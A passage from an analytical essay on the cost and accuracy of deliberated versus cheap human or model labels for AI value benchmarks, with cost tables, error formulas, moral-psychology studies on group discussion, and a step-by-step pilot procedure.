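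Average prices also understate the cost per item of small online events. About $57,600 of the central event's budget covers salaries, the lottery, support staff and the platform. Each room adds about $6,300, including briefings for its 13 usable items. A builder with $100,000 could therefore afford six or seven rooms and about 86 items, rather than the 140 the average price implies. At $1 million the average price is probably more accurate, because organising well over a hundred rooms would take more staff.

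At central prices, a $100,000 benchmark has a margin of error, for a score near 50%, of about 8 points with online groups and 5 with small groups of crowdworkers, before any clustering penalty. The margin is about 10 points with a survey and less than 2 with single crowdworkers or a checked model. The same budget buys only eight jury verdicts, which are too few for a useful score, and the 83 verdicts that $1 million buys still leave a margin of 11 points.

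With a split questionnaire and 200 respondents per item, a label would cost $290, so $100,000 would buy about 340 survey items instead of 110.

These margins measure only chance. A narrow one for a cheap method says nothing about whether its labels are systematically wrong.

### Which input changes the result most

The table below shows how many more items the same money buys when one input improves by a quarter and the others stay the same. Staff time includes writing the briefings, except for juries, where savings on the final report cover that work.

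| Improvement | Citizens' jury | Online group | Small groups of crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter more items in the same time | +25% | +13% | +8% |
| Honorarium or pay a quarter lower | +5% | +4% | +10% |
| A quarter fewer unusable verdicts | +3% | +4% | +3% |
| A quarter less staff time | +11% | +20% | +19% |

With a jury, benchmark size depends most on how many items are labelled per session, since nearly all the money pays for days of meetings. Staff time matters more with online groups and crowdworkers, because they need a briefing for every item. A builder who can reuse checked background material, or have a model draft it, should do that before cutting anyone's pay.

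Comparing equal percentage changes is not enough, because some inputs vary much more than others. Daily honoraria differed by less than half between events, whereas the jury estimates ranged from one question to 50. Dropout can also matter a great deal for small groups that need a dissenter, even though it looks unimportant in the table.

Adding a fifth item to each online session brings the 13% gain but leaves 20% less time to discuss each item. I would cut staff time first, as long as someone still checks the briefings.

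### How these sizes compare with existing value benchmarks

*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine other value benchmarks alongside its own set of 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. The smallest of the ten is MoralBench, with 162 items, and the largest is MULTITP, with 98,400 across 107 languages. MoralBench is the only one the paper describes as built by people alone.

The next table gives the cost of labelling five benchmarks of different sizes at the central prices:

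| Benchmark | Items | Jury | Online group | Small groups | Survey | Single crowdworkers | Checked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralBench | 162 | $1.9m | $117,000 | $45,000 | $153,000 | $3,600 | $2,800 |
| DailyDilemmas | 1,360 | $16m | $980,000 | $374,000 | $1.3m | $30,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-ValueBench | 4,335 | $52m | $3.1m | $1.2m | $4.1m | $95,000 | $74,000 |
| D2VBench | 10,000 | $120m | $7.2m | $2.8m | $9.5m | $220,000 | $170,000 |
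| VAL-Bench | 114,745 pairs | $1.4bn | $83m | $32m | $108m | $2.5m | $2.0m |

With $1 million, juries can't label even MoralBench's 162 items at the central price, though they can at the low price. Online groups can label just about as many items as DailyDilemmas contains, and small groups of crowdworkers can label somewhat more. A survey with 1,000 respondents per item can label slightly fewer, but with 200 respondents per item, labeling a benchmark the size of DailyDilemmas would cost about $394,000. Only single crowdworkers and language models can label 10,000 items within the budget.

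They could probably manage a benchmark of VAL-Bench's size too. The central prices are based on staff time growing in proportion to the number of items, which is too pessimistic for repetitive work. Five crowdworkers' judgments on each of 114,745 items would cost about $180,000 in pay and fees.

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) didn't need any of these labels because it measured consistency. A language model extracted opposing positions from Wikipedia sections with headings such as "Criticism". Each tested model then argued for one side and, separately, for the other, and another model scored whether the two answers expressed a consistent view. The researchers needed only 200 human annotations, to check the scoring model. But a model can be consistent while holding values that most people reject, and scoring consistency doesn't require reference answers. The benchmark's 115,000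 pairs are therefore not evidence that anyone can afford 115,000 reference answers.

Other large benchmarks involve more human work, but not from a representative public. For D2VBench, models generated the dilemmas and four possible actions for each. Two annotators then wrote the points that a good justification of each action should cover, and an expert checked them. There are about 13 points per action and more than 500,000 in total.

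For *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), psychologists vetted and repaired each of 4,335 machine-written tasks for AI agents. If each task took 15 minutes at $50 an hour, both **invented values**, the vetting would have cost about $54,000. This is a realistic way to get thousands of well-made items, but they reflect what specialists consider a fair test, not what the public would decide after discussion.

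A benchmark with 10,000 items already gives an overall score with a margin of error of 1 point, and 114,745 items reduce that to 0.3. The extra items are useful mainly for separate scores by subject. D2VBench divides its dilemmas into 16 themes, and health has only 188, so the margin for a health score alone is about 7 points. If a builder with $100,000 spread 140 online verdicts evenly over 16 themes, each would have about nine, and the margin would be more than 30 points. She would do better to spend the whole budget on one theme, such as AI in home care.

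## Deciding whether a deliberated label is worth its price

With $100,000, a benchmark builder can label about 360 items using small groups of crowdworkers who discuss them, or about 4,500 using crowdworkers who answer alone. The larger benchmark has a much smaller sampling error. But if she wants to know what people would say after a discussion, and discussion changes their answers on some items, the larger benchmark also has a systematic error. Labelling another 4,500 items the same way wouldn't reduce it.

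### When the smaller benchmark is more accurate

Suppose each item permits only two answers, as in a version of the medicine item that asks whether the assistant should tell the daughter without her father's consent. Let *a* be the share of items on which a model matches the deliberated label, and *e* the share on which the cheap label differs from the deliberated one. Assume for now that these differences are unrelated to the model's answers.

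Where the two labels are the same, the model matches the cheap label with probability *a*. Where they differ, it matches the cheap label only if it misses the deliberated one, which has probability 1 − *a*. So:

> **reported score** = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *a* − *e*(2*a* − 1)

If the model's true score is 80% and a tenth of the cheap labels differ from the deliberated ones, the reported score is 74%, which is 6 points too low. A benchmark of *n* deliberated items has a standard error of √(0.16/*n*), which is also 6 points when *n* is about 44. With more items, the deliberated benchmark is typically more accurate than a cheap one of any size.

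| Cheap labels that differ | Reported score (true score 80%) | Systematic error | Deliberated items with the same typical error | Cost at $275 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78.8% | 1.2 points | 1,111 | $306,000 |
| 10% | 74% | 6 points | 44 | $12,000 |
| 20% | 68% | 12 points | 11 | $3,000 |

Halving *e* quadruples the break-even number. When *e* is 2%, deliberation is hard to justify for an overall score. When it is 20%, eleven deliberated items do as well as any number of cheap ones, but only because the cheap ones are so poor. A score from eleven items has a margin of error of 24 points, so neither benchmark would be very useful.

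The 44 items must also be independent. If each online room decides 13 items, the clustering penalty of 2.2 from the earlier example raises the number of items needed to about 98.

Cheap labels distort the scores of good models most. A model that matches half the deliberated labels correctly scores 50% whatever *e* is, but a model that matches all of them scores 90% instead of 100% when *e* is 10%.

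The formula can also give the wrong direction for the error. If the model tends to give the same answers people give in haste, the cheap labels will overstate its score. With *e* at 10% and a true score of 80%, the reported score could be from 70% to 90%, depending on which labels differ.

Some of the difference between deliberated and crowdworker labels may be due to chance rather than discussion. Suppose opinion divides 60–40 on a third of the items and 80–20 on the rest. A majority of five crowdworkers will then differ from the majority of all crowdworkers on about 14% of items by chance. Asking 15 workers instead halves that to 7% and adds about $3 to the cost of each label. A builder should try using more crowdworkers before paying anyone to deliberate.

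### What cheap labels do to rankings

If the differences are unrelated to the models' answers, cheap labels narrow the gap between two models but keep the models in the right order. Suppose model A's true score is 80% and model B's is 75%. With *e* at 10%, they score 74% and 70%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4. In general, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derive the same factor for any noisy labels on yes-or-no items.

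A narrower gap takes more items to detect. In the earlier example, the builder needed about 460 shared items to tell A from B with deliberated labels, and she would need about 730 with these cheap labels. But 730 labels from crowdworkers answering alone cost $16,000, while 460 from small groups cost $127,000. Someone who only wants to rank models should therefore buy cheap labels, as long as the differences are unrelated to the models' answers.

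If they aren't, changing just a few labels can reverse the order. Suppose that out of 100 items, both models match the deliberated label on 70, only A matches on ten, only B on five, and neither on 15. A leads by 80 to 75. If the cheap labels differ from the deliberated ones on just three of the ten items that only A got right, A loses three points and B gains three, so B wins by 78 to 77. This could easily happen if both B and people who answer in 20 seconds tend to favour telling the family.

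In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show how badly model-supplied labels can distort a ranking. If every model being tested is right wherever the labeller is right, then on yes-or-no items each further correct answer contradicts a wrong label and loses the model a point, so the ranking is exactly reversed. They also had Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, label a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its labels badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading models.

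A builder who knows that a fraction *e* of labels differ, but not which ones, can trust only gaps of more than 2*e* between models' scores. If *e* is 10%, the gap must exceed 20 points, far more than usually separates leading models.

### How often discussion changes the answer

No study appears to have measured *e* directly on a set of benchmark items. Keshmirian's thesis cites a review of moral psychology up to 2017 in which only about 1% of studies dealt with groups. Most group studies that compare answers before and after a discussion report only averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions.

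*Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a useful exception. The researchers gave 183 young people in China two dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. Participants answered alone, then discussed each dilemma in groups of three, usually for less than five minutes, and had to agree on an answer.

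| Participants and dilemma | Would act, deciding alone | Would act, deciding as a group | People whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, trolley | 45.5% | 35.5% | 30 of 93 (32%) |
| Adults, footbridge | 24.2% | 3.0% | 23 of 99 (23%) |
| Adolescents, trolley | 77.4% | 84.6% | 15 of 78 (19%) |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 54.8% | 60.7% | 27 of 84 (32%) |

In the last row, nearly a third of the adolescents changed their answers, but the average moved by only 6 points because 16 switched towards pushing the man and 11 switched away from it.

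More than a quarter of the answers changed, but the majority stayed the same in all four rows. A benchmark that records only the majority answer would have gained nothing from these discussions. Four labels are too few to conclude that *e* is small, but they show that it can be much lower than the share of people who change their minds. The case for deliberation is stronger if a benchmark records the whole distribution, since the share of adults willing to push the man fell by 21 points.

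These were group decisions, and some participants may have gone along with an answer they didn't believe. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked for private answers instead. They gave 119 Japanese students the trolley dilemma three times. With five seconds to answer, 52.9% said they would pull the lever. This fell to 43.7% after a questionnaire and unlimited time to think alone, and to 37.0% after a five-minute group discussion. The majority answer did change, but it changed after the students thought alone, before the group discussion.

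More than half of the total shift came before the discussion. Every student answered in the same order, so some of this early shift may have come from repeating the question or from the questionnaire. Still, a builder should try giving crowdworkers a minute to reconsider before paying for a group discussion.

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019) had far more participants, with 3,288 people at one live event and 582 at another. They rated the acceptability of controversial actions from 0 to 10, discussed each for up to two minutes in groups of three, and then rated it again individually. The group's average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions, by about 1.1 points on average, and less extreme in 42.5%, by about 1.5 points. Shifts of this size would change a yes-or-no label mainly in groups that started near the middle of the scale.

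Longer deliberation can change answers much more. The Finnish Citizens' Parliament lasted a weekend, and the average answer crossed the midpoint of the scale on at least two of its four initiatives. Its participants also read an information pack, whereas the trolley dilemma already contains every fact that matters. The medicine item is in between, because it leaves out details that a briefing could supply. *e* is therefore probably higher for items where people learn something new.

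A builder also can't predict which way discussion will push the answers. In Curseu, Fodor and colleagues' *“Me” versus “We” in moral dilemmas*, 221 people answered ten dilemmas alone and then in small groups, and the groups were more willing to sacrifice one person for many. The adults in Jiang and colleagues' study became less willing. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because they asked participants what they themselves would do, while an earlier study asked its participants to judge someone else's action. A small change in an item's wording might therefore alter the effect of discussion.

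For short scenarios and brief discussions, 10% seems a reasonable placeholder for *e*. It is close to the share of individual answers that changed in small groups on language tasks, but the true figure for value labels could plausibly be 2% or 20%. The break-even numbers in the table vary greatly over that range, so a builder needs a pilot to estimate *e*.

### Whether discussion only produces conformity

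People may change their answers simply because they don't like being outnumbered. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) summarizes an experiment by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami in which groups agreed on answers that their members didn't necessarily accept. Discussion left the members' individual judgments unchanged.

People can also conform without hearing any arguments. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, a judgment weakened if the person changed the verdict or became less confident. This happened to 5.3% of judgments when people simply answered again, and to 15.9% after they saw how others had divided. The figure was 27.3% for people who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. *The Dark Side of Morality* links moral talk to groups becoming more extreme and cites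 evidence that juries impose more severe punishments.

Recording private answers after the discussion instead of a joint decision removes some of this pressure. In Navajas and colleagues' study, private ratings moved toward the extremes no more often than away from them. But people who learned they were in the minority also gave their second answers individually, so privacy isn't complete protection.

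A pilot can test for conformity by having some workers discuss their answers and showing the rest only how others answered. If both groups change their answers equally often and in the same direction, the builder has little reason to pay for the discussion. If the discussion has a different effect, the arguments probably mattered, but no experiment could prove that the new answers were better. Paying for deliberation makes sense only for someone who already thinks a moral judgment is worth more after the person making it has heard objections.

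### Whether a survey is the right choice at any price

If a benchmark is meant to show what the public thinks now, a deliberated label is the wrong measurement. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference* observes that conferences in which a representative sample of citizens discusses policy generally shift their opinions, so the participants come to differ from the public they were chosen to represent. For this purpose, *e* is the error in the deliberated labels, and it remains even when they are cheaper than survey labels.

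This objection holds for that purpose, but many builders have a different one. An AI company deciding how its assistant should treat the old man may want to know what people would accept once they had considered his privacy and the danger to his health, rather than how they react before they have thought about the problem. A survey with a paragraph of background partly meets that need, and the experiment with the Japanese students suggests that time to think can matter as much as discussion. The builder should therefore compare deliberation with that kind of survey as well as with 20-second answers.

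### Whether to label cheaply and correct later

The builder can label everything cheaply and correct the score afterwards if she knows *e* and the differences are unrelated to the model's answers. She reverses the formula, so a reported 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2), or 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar correction for models that grade other models, using separate error rates for right and wrong answers.

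A more robust method works without assuming which labels differ. The builder labels every item cheaply and has groups deliberate on a random sample. Suppose a model scores 74% on 1,000 cheap labels. On a separate random sample of 50 items with both kinds of label, it matches 41 deliberated labels and 38 cheap ones. The cheap labels understate its score by 6 points on the sample, so the corrected score is 80%. The builder calculates the correction separately for each model, so the method also works when one model gives the same hasty answers as people.

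The correction reduces the need for deliberated labels but doesn't eliminate it. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the cheap labeller is no more accurate than the model being tested, no such method can cut the number of deliberated labels needed by more than half. The result applies to crowdworkers standing in for experts as well as models standing in for people. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

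When the labeller is more accurate than the model, the share of deliberated labels saved depends on *e*. If the true score is 80%, the differences are unrelated and cheap labels are plentiful, the saving is at most 88% when *e* is 2%, 53% when it is 10%, and 26% when it is 20%.

Buying individual labels for many items and deliberated labels for some of them is often the best use of a budget. For $100,000, a builder could buy about 1,350 labels from crowdworkers answering alone and have small groups discuss about 350 of the same items. With *e* at 10%, the margin of error on a score near 80% would be about 3.3 points, compared with 4.1 if she spent everything on deliberation. These figures leave out the cost of writing the extra items.

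Deliberated labels also go out of date, and the more a label cost, the more its owner loses. People may feel differently about an assistant that reports to relatives once such assistants are common. But their quick answers will change too, and so will the models that supply cheap labels. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for models trained to grade other models' answers. Updating a deliberated label also costs less than making the first one, because the briefing already exists. New small-group verdicts on an existing item cost roughly $100, at about $27 per usable verdict, compared with $275 originally. The saving is smaller if the facts have changed and someone has to revise the briefing.

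### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide what the labels are for. If the benchmark should report current opinion, use a survey and skip the remaining steps. If it should report considered judgments, decide whether it needs an overall score, a ranking of models, or a reliable answer to each item.

2. Set the largest tolerable error. For an overall score, divide it by 2*a* − 1 to find the largest acceptable *e*. An error of 3 points at a true score of 80% allows *e* to be 5%. For a ranking, decide how small a gap between models the benchmark must detect.

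3. Run a pilot on about 50 randomly chosen items. Labels from small groups would cost about $13,750, and crowdworkers answering alone would add about $1,100. Use at least 15 of those workers per item, so that chance differences don't look like an effect of discussion, and ask them to reconsider their answers once. If 10% of the labels differ, the margin of error on *e* is about 8 points, so the pilot can tell 2% from 20% but not 5% from 10%. Use people even if simulated discussions would be cheaper. According to Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, discussion also makes groups of models more utilitarian, but for different reasons than it does people.

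4. Have a second set of groups decide the same 50 items, for about $5,000. Some of the measured difference comes from chance variation between groups. If the two sets disagree on 10% of items, each probably differs from the usual group verdict on about 5%. A measured difference of 14% between cheap and deliberated labels would then mean that *e* is really about 10%.

5. Score a few models against both kinds of label. If *e* is clearly below the limit and the models keep the same order, buy cheap labels for the rest. If not, or if the pilot can't settle it, label everything cheaply and use the pilot items as the start of a larger deliberated sample for correcting the scores. Pay for deliberation on every item only if each label has to be reliable on its own. Choose online groups over crowdworkers if the verdicts should come from a cross-section of the public, and a jury only if there are a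 few difficult questions and the benchmark will use its reasons.
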